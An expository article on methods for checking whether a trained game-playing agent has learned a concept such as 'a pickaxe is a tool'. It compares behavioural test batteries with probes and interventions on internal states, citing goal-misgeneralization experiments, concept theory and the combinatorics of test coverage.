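# Verifying That a Trained Agent Has Learned a Concept: Behavioural Tests and Maps of Its Internals

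## The question and the two ways of answering it

A neural network trained to act in a game picks up regularities that nobody wrote into it. Its developers can easily measure how well it plays, but whether it has learned a particular concept, such as "tool", is a separate question. Researchers can answer it in two broad ways. They can design tests and watch what the network does, or look inside the network for something that corresponds to the concept.

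Jaime Ruiz (2019), in *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks*, asks a manageable version of the question: if someone trains an agent in Minetest, an open-source game in which players dig up and place blocks, at what point in training does the agent learn that a pickaxe is a tool? Ruiz posted this in August 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The post came out of a summer programme whose participants had one day to write up ideas they had been thinking about (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*). Ruiz called it a collection of preliminary thoughts and claimed no new results, but it is a good place to start because it compares both methods on one example and assesses each.

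It is not obvious what would make "a pickaxe is a tool" true of an agent. Ruiz proposed using the game's source code to define the sentence's meaning. If the code contains a Tool class and a Pickaxe class that inherits from it, the sentence means that Pickaxe implements every relevant aspect of Tool. The real engine, which its developers renamed Luanti in October 2024, has a category that can serve as the Tool class. *Items*, a page of Luanti's documentation, classes every item as a node (a placeable block), a tool or a "craftitem". A tool has a wear value between 0 and 65,535 and cannot share an inventory slot with another copy of itself, and only tools can go into the special repair recipe. The page's examples include wooden and stone pickaxes. It also describes this definition as "purely technical", so a game's author may register something that players use as a tool under another type.

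### An invented agent and its parts

The example from here on is an invented agent that plays a block-building game with Luanti's item rules. It observes the screen and its inventory, and earns reward for every block of stone it brings home. In training it handled stone and iron pickaxes but never encountered a bronze one.

"Agent" here means a trained neural network that receives observations and chooses actions. The network is a long chain of arithmetic steps whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters towards values that earn more reward. Developers design only this training process, so no programmer wrote a rule about pickaxes into the invented agent. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that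 training produces.

When an observation enters the network, each step of the chain produces intermediate numbers, called activations. The internal state is the full set of activations at one moment. Suppose the invented agent has 512 activations, which form one pattern when it holds an iron pickaxe and another when it holds dirt. Anyone who can run the network can print all 512, but none has a label such as "tool".

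A symbolic model, by contrast, describes the concept explicitly, using only named variables and rules. For the pickaxe, it could be a small class hierarchy in which Pickaxe inherits from Tool the rule that a stack never holds more than one item. A reader who has never seen a bronze pickaxe can infer from the hierarchy that the same rule applies to it. Ruiz's question is essentially whether anything in the agent functions like that inheritance.

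### Why a high score does not settle it

The cheapest evidence is reward. If the invented agent brings home plenty of stone and never wastes time trying to stack two pickaxes, it seems to have grasped at least that much about tools. But compare two rules it might have learned. One is "do not stack tools". The other is "do not stack anything with a handle and a grey head". Stone and iron pickaxes both have grey heads, so in training the two rules always recommend the same action. Write $\pi_C(o)$ for the action that the concept recommends on observation $o$, $\pi_S(o)$ for the action that the shortcut recommends, and $J_{\text{train}}$ for the average total reward in training. Then

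$$\pi_C(o)=\pi_S(o)\ \text{ for every } o \text{ that arises in training} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J_{\text{train}}(\pi_C)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi_S).$$

The concept and the shortcut produce the same actions in training, so they earn the same reward. Since reward doesn't favour either one, the network learns whichever is easier. The two would lead to different actions with a bronze pickaxe, but there were none in training.

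Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately built such a situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end as competently as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. We would expect this from the argument above, because "get the coin" then earns more reward than "move right" in some training levels.

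In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "yellow" or "line", and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

Langosco and colleagues set these traps deliberately. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes one that arose by accident in the video game Pong. The computer opponent in Pong follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the height of its paddle and the height of the ball correlate at above 99%. Delfosse and colleagues had built agents whose decisions pass through a readable decision tree, and one agent's tree showed that it compared its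 own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. Agents trained without access to the opponent's position could play with the opponent visible or invisible, so the game does not require the shortcut.

In the Pong case, a hasty look inside the networks could also have misled. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the deep networks were attending to the right things.

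Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory, mostly in ways that make the game easier. In one variation of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, all the cars stand still. The easier versions matter because added difficulty alone could explain an agent's failure on a harder one. On a set of 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the variations than on the originals. For 15 games, Blüml and colleagues also recruited ordinary players online, who practised the original, played it for 15 minutes and then played one variation for another 15. The players improved on 13 of the variations, did slightly worse on Bank Heist and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the deep agent that adapted best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of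 the 15.

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and because they expected people to cope, so that last figure is not a failure rate. The human players also met the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. On the wider set, IMPALA's average was still above the human expert score after its drop. This evidence doesn't support the title's full claim, but it does show that agents with high scores often depend on features of the training game that a human player can do without, and that you can't tell from the score which features those are.

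### Testing what the agent does

One of Ruiz's two approaches is a test battery, a set of situations that each come with a stated expectation of what an agent that has the concept will do. A tester can put two iron pickaxes in the invented agent's inventory and see whether it tries to stack them, or give it a badly worn pickaxe and see whether it tries to use the repair recipe. If the agent leaves the two pickaxes unstacked, that is evidence that it has learned one aspect of the Tool class.

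Ruiz thought that this approach quickly runs into trouble because it is very hard to make sure that the battery covers every relevant aspect of the concept. He gave the example of an agent that does not try to stack iron pickaxes but might try to stack bronze ones if it found any. The number of tests may also be very large, since every material can be combined with every degree of wear and everything a player can do with a tool. His other objection had more to do with his purpose than with the method. He wanted to retrieve knowledge directly from the network, and a battery only records what the network does.

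The Pong case partly supports his worry. Testers could have run ordinary games for years without exposing the shortcut, but one change, hiding the opponent, exposed it at once. The quality of a set of tests therefore depends heavily on which situations the tester chooses, and the number of tests is a poor measure of it.

### Mapping the internal state

Ruiz's other approach is a structure-preserving mapping between what the network has learned and the Pickaxe and Tool classes. This structural map is a function from the network's internal states to values of the symbolic model's variables. For the invented agent, it would take the 512 numbers and return, for example, "item in hand: iron pickaxe; tool: yes; stackable: no". Preserving structure could mean that whenever the map returns "pickaxe", it also returns "tool".

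Ruiz judged this approach "more exhaustive" than a battery and wrote that it does not require tests, but how to define the map and what structure it should preserve become "the crux of the whole problem". For example, suppose the invented agent's map recognises pickaxes from the 512 numbers and then looks up in a table that pickaxes are tools. It will preserve the relation perfectly, but only because its builder put the relation in the table.

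Ruiz cited a rough example of the approach, a study of agents trained to play capture the flag in which a classifier read true-or-false facts from the agents' internal states. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a labelled property from internal states. To build one for the invented agent, a researcher records the agent's internal state at several thousand moments, labels each moment by whether the agent was holding a tool, and trains the probe to predict the label from the recorded state. If the probe also succeeds on moments it wasn't trained on, the internal state contains information about tools, at least for moments like those.

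Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, and that it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirm these by other means, chiefly interventions. In an intervention, a researcher changes part of the internal state while the network runs to see how the output changes. For example, the invented agent is holding dirt and is about to stack it with more dirt. A researcher sets the part of the internal state from which the probe reads "tool" to the value it has when the agent holds a pickaxe. If the agent now leaves the dirt unstacked, that part of the state plays a role in its decisions about stacking. If it stacks the dirt as before, the probe may have found information that the agent does not use for these decisions.

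Both of Ruiz's verdicts need checking, especially the claim that a map requires no tests. Someone has to choose the moments on which to train and check the probe. If every tool among them is a stone or iron pickaxe, a probe for "grey head with a handle" will score as well as a probe for "tool", and the bronze pickaxe is as much of a problem for the map as it was for the battery. An intervention also starts from an observation that the researcher picked. Ruiz was partly right, since a map is defined for every internal state, including those that no tester has produced, but that doesn't show the map is correct for those states. Evidence that it is correct has to come from cases, unless someone can prove it from the network's parameters.

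Work on a real agent in the same game proceeded in much the same way. In *Minetester* (2023), Curtis Huebner, Robert Klassert and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI trained a small network to break wood in Minetest, then tried to find out how it steered towards trees. They began with its internals, computing which images would push the network to turn left or right. This gave them what they called "very flimsy evidence" that the network turns towards whatever looks rough, as trees do. They then tested its behaviour on screenshots to check that it was steering by what it saw. Mirroring a picture reversed the preferred direction. The network still steered towards trees in night scenes, where trees are brighter than their surroundings, which ruled out a rule based on light and dark. Returning to the internals, they found one neuron in the second layer and another in the third that responded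 fairly consistently to trees. They calculated that a small change in the third-layer neuron's activation would strongly affect the choice of direction, and the effect had the expected sign. They could not match many other second-layer features to anything they could name, and they reported that they did not fully understand the network.

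## Writing down what having the concept requires

Whether the EleutherAI network had the concept of a tree, or only a habit of steering towards rough-looking things, depends on what having the concept requires. A researcher has to decide this before using either method, because a behavioural test needs an expected result and a probe needs labels. The researcher writes the decision down as a concept claim, which states what the agent must do or represent to count as having the concept.

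### When the game's code defines the concept

For the invented agent, the game's code supplies most of the claim. If the relevant properties of the Tool class are $T_1,\dots,T_n$, Ruiz's reading of "a pickaxe is a tool" comes to

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Pickaxe}(x)\rightarrow T_1(x)\wedge\dots\wedge T_n(x)\bigr).$$

Luanti's rules on wear, stacking and repair give three properties to start with. The formula covers every pickaxe, including bronze ones.

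These properties are facts about the game. To get a claim about the agent, the researcher restates each one as something the agent does or represents. For example, "pickaxes do not stack" might become "the agent does not try to stack two pickaxes". An agent that never stacks anything would also satisfy that claim, so the researcher should add that the agent does stack dirt when it is short of slots.

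The researcher must also decide what "relevant" covers. The game stores wear as a number, but suppose the invented agent sees only a bar under the item's picture. The exact number then makes no difference to what the agent should do, so the claim can leave it out. The researcher must also choose whose use of "tool" counts. If the game's designer registered a bucket as a craftitem, an agent that groups buckets with pickaxes is wrong by the code's definition, though many players would group them the same way.

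### When there is no code to consult

Ruiz's other example was the fact that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique. No source code defines "capital", so he suggested an ontology, which in information science is a formal description of the categories and entities in a domain, with their properties and relations. The capture-the-flag study he cited used a very simple one, a list of 200 true-or-false facts about the game.

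Ruiz warned that an ontology adds a layer between the world and the question, and that it may leave out something relevant. Any error in the ontology affects both methods. Suppose it allows each country only one capital. A tester who relies on it will mark an agent wrong for treating both Pretoria and Cape Town as capitals of South Africa, and a researcher who uses it to train a probe will train on wrong labels.

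Everyday concepts are harder to write down than capitals. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models try to improve short definitions of 20 ordinary concepts, such as "friend" and "game". In each of 50 rounds, one model looked for a case that the definition got wrong, and another rewrote the definition to deal with it. For example, "A game is an activity done for fun" fails for a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Their accuracy, as rated by another language model, improved modestly in the first two rounds and not at all after that.

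Poor counterexamples may explain part of this. By the rating model's count, the share of valid ones fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end, so the models were often repairing definitions that had nothing wrong with them. Stronger models or patient philosophers might do better. But people also disagreed about the cases. When Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from a separate run, any two of the five agreed on only 57% to 78% of them. No single ontology will satisfy everyone for concepts like these, so a claim that an agent has learned one has to state which version it uses.

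### Four things that "has the concept" can mean

Even with a good reference, people can mean different things when they say an agent has a concept. They may mean that it sorts instances correctly, carries the information internally, uses the information when it acts, or can combine the concept with others.

Sorting has the longest history as a test. Many philosophers have thought of concepts as abilities. On that view, the concept "cat" might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Christopher Peacocke developed a detailed version in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He argued that a concept's possession condition, meaning what it takes for a thinker to have it, makes it the concept it is. To have the concept "and", for example, a thinker must find certain inferences, such as the step from $p$ and $q$ to "$p$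 and $q$", immediately compelling because of their form.

Under that last requirement, the invented agent should leave pickaxes unstacked because they are tools. If it does so because they have grey heads, it reaches the right result for the wrong reason and meets only part of a condition like Peacocke's.

Jerry Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book, objected that nobody can say which abilities belong in a possession condition. People who have the concept "dog" can usually tell a dog bath from a bird bath, but someone could have the concept without being able to do that. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" may not be essential. If dogs turned out to be Martian robots, a possibility Fodor took from Hilary Putnam, a person could fully understand "dog" and reject the inference. Peacocke proposed that two concepts differ if swapping one for the other can turn an obvious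 statement into an informative one. Fodor replied that a man who doesn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same would find it very useful to learn that they do, although the two words express one concept.

Fodor took this argument further in *Having Concepts* (2004). If every inference about dogs is part of the concept, people who disagree about dogs never share it. Including only some inferences requires a principled way to choose them, and Fodor thought nobody had found one. In his view, having the concept "dog" means being able to think about dogs as such. Someone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals may be thinking about dogs without thinking of them as dogs.

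Fodor's objection is serious for a general theory of concepts, but a claim that an agent has learned a concept requires less. Whoever makes the claim can stipulate the required abilities, as the game's programmers did when they defined tools, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence of anything beyond those abilities. Fodor's alternative is of little use to a tester because it offers no procedure for finding out whether an agent is thinking of pickaxes as pickaxes. But his Granny example describes the grey-head shortcut well, in which an agent can respond to exactly the right objects under the wrong description.

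The demands about information and use concern what happens inside the agent. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asked what it takes for part of a language model to represent a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. Harding took three criteria, Information, Use and Misrepresentation, from the philosophy of cognitive science.

Information requires the model's internal states, taken across all the inputs of a task, to be informative about the property. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the internal state, a natural measure is the mutual information

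$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the invented agent is holding a tool half the time. Then $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If the state always settles whether the item is a tool, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the state is no help at all, the mutual information is zero.

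Use requires the model to rely on this information to perform the task. Harding predicts that the model would perform worse if someone reduced the information in its internal state and changed nothing else. The prediction is always about a particular task. The invented agent might rely on "tool" when it tidies its inventory but ignore it when it decides what to repair, so anyone claiming that the agent has the concept has to specify which decisions the claim covers.

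The misrepresentation criterion requires that the internal state can be wrong. Harding imagines that the language model BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can be in its "verb" state when the word is a noun. The invented agent might likewise see a stick in poor light, enter the state it normally has for a pickaxe, and leave two sticks unstacked. Such a mistake would support the idea that the state stands for "tool", because the state would explain the agent's failure as well as its successes. Harding does not claim that the three criteria are strictly necessary and sufficient, but allows that experimenters can treat them as roughly that in practice.

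The requirement that concepts combine goes back to Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must have the conceptual resources to think that $a$ is $G$, for every property $G$ they have a conception of. *The generality of particular thought* states the constraint in both directions, so the same person must also be able to think that $b$ is $F$ and that $c$ is $F$. The paper argues against a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

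Similarly, Fodor noted that no mind seems able to grasp "Mary loves John" without also being able to grasp "John loves Mary", and he explained this by supposing that thoughts have reusable parts. An agent with reusable parts for "bronze", "worn" and "pickaxe" should be able to cope with a worn bronze pickaxe the first time it finds one. We have no reason to expect this of an agent that has memorised a separate rule for each familiar item. It would be unreasonable to require every combination, so a concept claim should list the ones it covers.

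In 1998, Fodor had combined several of these demands into five conditions that he thought any theory of concepts must meet. Concepts must be able to act as causes and effects in the mind. They must apply to things in the world, correctly or incorrectly, and they must combine into thoughts. Many of them must be learnable, and different people must be able to share them. Lovering and Pavlick later based tests for neural networks on these conditions.

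Fodor's condition about sharing is a useful check on how strict a claim should be. He thought that he and a four-year-old both had the concept "house", although he knew far more about houses. A concept claim that an agent fails just because it has never come across the repair recipe measures the agent's experience of the game more than its grasp of "tool".

### Which method can check which demand

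A test battery bears directly on sorting and combination, since both show up in what the agent does. It also gives indirect evidence about information. If $h$ is the agent's full internal state and its action $a$ depends on the situation only through $h$, the action cannot be more informative about the property than the state is:

$$I(Z;a)\le I(Z;h).$$

If an agent reliably treats tools differently from other items, its internal state must distinguish them, perhaps by their grey heads. But the state may also contain information that never affects the agent's actions, and a researcher has to look inside the agent to find it.

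Use is the hardest of the four to establish from behaviour. A battery can show that the agent's actions vary with whether an item is a tool, but the agent could be relying on something that only correlates with being a tool. Researchers can rule out particular alternatives, such as the grey head, by choosing items carefully. Intervening on the internal state tests a candidate directly. A map can also add evidence about combination, because a researcher can check whether the same part of the state marks iron and bronze pickaxes as tools or the agent handles each material separately.

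### Concepts that nobody asks about or can name

Both methods find only what someone thought to test for. If the capture-the-flag agents had learned a fact outside the list of 200, the classifiers would not have revealed it. Ruiz saw this as a severe problem wherever people need a network to be completely transparent.

The goal Daniel Filan proposed in *Challenge* (2021) doesn't have that restriction. It is to know everything that the best program for the board game Go knows about Go. He suggested KataGo, the best one publicly available at the time. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to an opponent who copies its moves, without playing the game out. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying all its numbers.

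In the comments, Richard Ngo thought that Filan had stretched the word "know" so far that it was no longer well defined, and asked him to restate the challenge without it. Ngo argued that for some meanings of "know", the task would be like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. Filan answered that the propositions could be as simple as "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but said he would be surprised if the work took less than ten person-years. Nisan imagined a system that could explain any move or principle as the program understood it, and adamShimi pointed out that someone would probably still need to ask it a relevant question.

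A narrow concept claim defines exactly what counts as having the concept. This avoids the argument about the word "know", but the claim gives no information about anything else the agent has learned.

Sometimes people can't ask whether a network has learned a concept, because they don't have the concept themselves. Ruiz imagined a network that learns general relativity by learning to predict the motions of the planets and stars, in a world where physicists haven't discovered the theory and mathematicians lack the tools to state it. Even if people there could perfectly extract what the network had learned, they couldn't understand it.

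A milder version could arise in the invented agent. Suppose it divides items into those worth keeping when its inventory is full and those worth dropping, with fresh pickaxes in one group and nearly broken ones in the other. A battery of tests for "tool" would give a puzzling mix of passes and failures, and a probe for "tool" might work most of the time. A researcher who studied the failures might guess the real category, since "worth keeping" is an idea people already have. In Ruiz's imagined world, the category would match no idea that people have, so the researcher could not guess it. His example is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence that real agents form such categories. The features that the EleutherAI researchers could not name are compatible with the idea, but a feature may also go unnamed because nobody has found the right description yet.

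### The claim for the pickaxe

An agent could satisfy the formula at the start of this section by learning three unconnected facts about pickaxes. But calling a pickaxe a tool implies that it shares those properties with other things, so the claim must include a second kind of tool. Suppose the invented agent also carried iron shovels in training and learned to repair both shovels and pickaxes.

The claim takes Luanti's item rules as its reference. Because Ruiz asked when in training the agent learns the concept, it applies to one saved copy of the network at a time. It covers stone, iron and bronze pickaxes that are new, half worn or nearly broken, and that lie in the agent's inventory or in a chest. That makes $3\times3\times2=18$ combinations. Iron shovels serve as the other tool, and dirt and sticks as items that are not tools. The agent has the concept "a pickaxe is a tool", for the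 purposes of this claim, if it meets four requirements:

1. Sorting: with pickaxes of all three materials, the agent does not try to stack them, allows for wear (for example by taking a spare when one is nearly broken), and uses the repair recipe on worn ones. It stacks dirt and sticks when it needs the space, and does not try to repair them.
2. Information: the agent's internal state distinguishes pickaxes and shovels from dirt and sticks.
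3. Use: if a researcher changes that part of the state so that it marks a pickaxe as something other than a tool, the agent tries to stack the pickaxe and stops trying to repair it. When the agent mistakes a stick for a tool, the same part of the state shows the mistake.
4. Combination: the agent meets the other three requirements in all 18 combinations, and the same part of its state marks both pickaxes and shovels as tools.

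The claim leaves out that pickaxes, unlike shovels, are good for digging stone quickly, so an agent could be poor at mining and still meet all four requirements.

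## Designing a behavioural test battery

The tester builds a test battery for the pickaxe claim by splitting the sorting requirement into its clauses and deriving one expected action from each.

| What the claim requires | Situation | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| Pickaxes do not stack | The inventory is full, with two iron pickaxes in separate slots, and there is stone to collect | Makes room without trying to stack the pickaxes |
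| The agent allows for wear | The pickaxe in hand is nearly broken, a long dig lies ahead, and there is a new pickaxe in a chest nearby | Takes the new one |
| It repairs worn pickaxes | It has two worn pickaxes and no new one | Uses the repair recipe |
| It stacks dirt and sticks | The inventory is full, with two small piles of dirt in separate slots, and there is stone to collect | Merges the piles |
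| It does not repair dirt or sticks | It has dirt, sticks and two worn pickaxes | Puts only the pickaxes into the repair recipe |

The tester keeps the expectations separate so that a failure can be traced to one clause. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson give the same reason for not putting everything into a few large tests, where a failure would suggest that some understanding is missing but not which part. They propose four signs that a system understands something: it can predict how the thing behaves, achieve goals that involve it, explain it, and recreate it. The invented agent cannot answer questions, so the tester has to give it goals. The agent's actions must then affect the goal through the property under test. If the agent can bring home just as much stone without repairing anything, a repair test mostly measures its habits.

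This is why the inventory in the first row is full. With free slots, an agent that knew nothing about tools would also leave the two pickaxes apart, because it would have no reason to touch them. In a good test, an agent without the concept is unlikely to pass. An example is a forced position in the board game Hex, where every move but one loses.

The test must also offer something the agent pursues. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated world in which AI agents take tests modelled on animal experiments, most of which use food as the reward. Its first category is plain food retrieval, which checks that an agent pursues food before other tests rely on this. The invented agent needs a similar check. If it never makes room for stone, even when it only has to drop some dirt, its behaviour with a full inventory is not evidence about tools.

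### Changing one thing at a time

When the agent does not stack two iron pickaxes, anything on the screen could be the cause. The tester can narrow it down by running the same situation twice with one difference. Replacing the iron pickaxes with sticks should change whether the agent tries to stack the items, but replacing them with bronze pickaxes should not.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language models one capability at a time. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the model's answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. In a directional test,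 the change should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive. Invariance and directional tests are practical because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for the original message.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's commercial model changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when they swapped one location for another, and in 34.6% of cases it rated a message as more positive after they added a negative phrase. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the sentences with negation in an ordinary validation set. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. The validation set apparently had too few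 difficult negations to expose a model that handles only the easy forms.

CheckList also helped the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model find many bugs they had not known about, even though they had already tested the model at length. In a session of about five hours, they thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. Passing a test was much less informative. When the commercial models passed simple checks for bias against groups of people, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

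### Making the concept and the shortcut disagree

A pair of tests rules out a shortcut only if following the shortcut would produce the wrong action in at least one of them. The tester therefore lists the most likely shortcuts and looks for situations where each would fail. For the invented agent, the obvious candidate is looking for a grey head with a handle, because in training all the tools had grey heads and nothing else did.

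The bronze pickaxe is a tool without a grey head. The tester also needs a grey-headed item that is not a tool. This could be an ornament, added to the game, that looks like a small grey hammer but is registered in the code as a craftitem, so it stacks. Four rules fit everything the agent saw in training, but they differ on the two new items.

| Rule the agent may have learned | Tries to stack bronze pickaxes | Tries to stack ornaments |
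|---|---|---|
| Leave tools apart | No | Yes |
| Leave grey-headed things apart | Yes | No |
| Leave apart anything that is a tool or has a grey head | No | No |
| Leave apart only tools with grey heads | Yes | Yes |

The bronze pickaxe alone cannot separate the first rule from the third, so the battery needs both items. An agent also can't tell from a grey hammer's picture alone that the code treats it as a craftitem, so to make the test fair, the tester shows one slot with the number 3 on it. Only stacks have a number, and tools never stack.

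Researchers usually test an agent trained on generated levels by running it on new levels from the same generator. This can miss a shortcut like the one learned by the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. They used 100,000 generated levels, so the agent could not simply memorise a route. But the generator always put the coin at the end, so testing on more of its levels would not have revealed that the agent had learned to head for the end of the level rather than for the coin.

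Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but the agent might have been heading either right or for the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues built a level in which the agent could pass through that wall. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right (n = 114). The network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned different shortcuts.

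The same researchers trained an agent in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The idea comes from a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses a version of the maze as a test case.

Adding some variety to training may not remove the shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Less variety was enough in a replication of CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Since the amount of variety needed differs so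 much between two simple games, a tester should include the conflict cases even when the training looks varied.

A shortcut can also be a useful step that the agent treats as the goal. In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key led to more reward. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The invented agent might similarly single out pickaxes because it hoards them, so the tester should check what it does with a pickaxe it doesn't need.

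### Fixing the score before the first run

A score can easily mislead even when the test situations are good. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The average was less informative than one situation in which an agent trained by another method went back for a coin while the standard agent stayed stuck.

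Before running the battery, the tester works out what each shortcut would score. Suppose the grey-head rule and the concept recommend the same action in 80 of 100 tests. An agent that uses the rule then scores 80%, which many people would call a pass. To avoid passing such an agent, the tester can score the 20 conflict cases separately and require the agent to pass them, whatever its average.

The scoring rule must also define how to classify the agent's actions. The tester might count dragging one pickaxe onto another within 200 steps as an attempt to stack, and might fail an agent that does nothing when a test requires it to make room. The rule also sets how many runs each test gets and how many failures the claim allows. A tester who settles these questions after watching the agent can always excuse a failure, for instance by deciding that bronze pickaxes were never part of the claim.

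Trying the battery on agents whose rules the tester already knows will show whether it can tell them apart. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) supplies two kinds of agents for this purpose, along with a testbed of 900 configurations (ten levels of 30 tasks, each in three variants). Agents that act at random show what score chance would produce, and agents with hand-coded rules show how well simple rules can do.

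*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) took this further with a battery for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. It tested its method of inferring abilities from the results on 30 synthetic agents of four types, including "Fraudster" agents, whose sophisticated behaviour could pass for object permanence, and "Achilles Heel" agents, which have object permanence but are weak in some other respect. A useful method has to identify object permanence in the Achilles Heel agents but not in the Fraudsters, whereas a plain average of scores could easily rank the Fraudsters higher.

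For the invented agent, the tester could write one script that follows the Tool class and another that follows the grey-head rule. If both scripts pass, the battery is not ready, because it does not distinguish the class from the rule.

### Covering the combinations

The combination requirement multiplies the number of situations. Suppose the tester widens the claim to six materials and four tool properties: wear, stacking, repair, and an invented rule that only tools fit on a tool rack. The tester also wants five inventory situations, such as a full inventory or a pickaxe in a chest, and ten scenes, from open daylight to a dark cave. That makes

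$$6\times4\times5\times10=1200$$

combinations. Coverage is the share of these that the battery exercises, and the tester can set a lower target than all of them. One common target is every pair of values, so that each material appears at least once in each scene, each property at least once in each inventory situation, and so on. If a particular pair of values is enough to make the agent fail, such a battery will expose it.

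Covering every pair of values takes at least 60 tests, because each test has one material and one scene and so covers only one of the $6\times10=60$ pairs of material and scene. Similarly, covering every triple takes at least $6\times5\times10=300$ tests, one for each combination of material, inventory situation and scene. In general, the minimum is at least the product of the two largest numbers of values for pairs, or the three largest for triples.

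Here the tester can reach both minimums exactly. Number the scenes $s=0,\dots,9$, the materials $m=0,\dots,5$, the situations $i=0,\dots,4$ and the properties $p=0,\dots,3$. To cover every pair, run each scene with each material once, and choose the other two values by

$$i=(s+m)\bmod 5,\qquad p=(m-s)\bmod 4,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With any one scene fixed, the six materials bring up every situation and every property. With any one material fixed, the ten scenes do the same. The 20 pairs of situation and property all turn up as well, as a reader can check by listing the tests. To cover every triple, run each combination of scene, material and situation once with

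$$p=(s+m+i)\bmod 4.$$

If the tester fixes any two of $s$, $m$ and $i$ and varies the third over all its values, $p$ takes all four values, so no triple is missing.

Both batteries can still miss a fault. Suppose the agent fails in only one of the 1,200 combinations, when it has to repair a bronze pickaxe that is in a chest in the dark cave. Let the cave be scene 9, bronze material 3, the chest situation 4 and repair property 2. The 60-test battery uses bronze in the cave once, with $i=12\bmod5=2$, so the pickaxe is not in a chest. The 300-test battery puts a bronze pickaxe in a chest in the cave, but with $p=16\bmod4=0$, so it tests wear instead of repair. If the tester had numbered everything at random, the smaller battery would have had a 5% chance of including the faulty combination and the larger one a 25% chance.

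Someone testing a simulated agent might run all 1,200 combinations, but the total grows quickly. Adding three degrees of wear and eight kinds of tool raises it to 28,800, while the lower limits rise only to 80 tests for pairs and 480 for triples.

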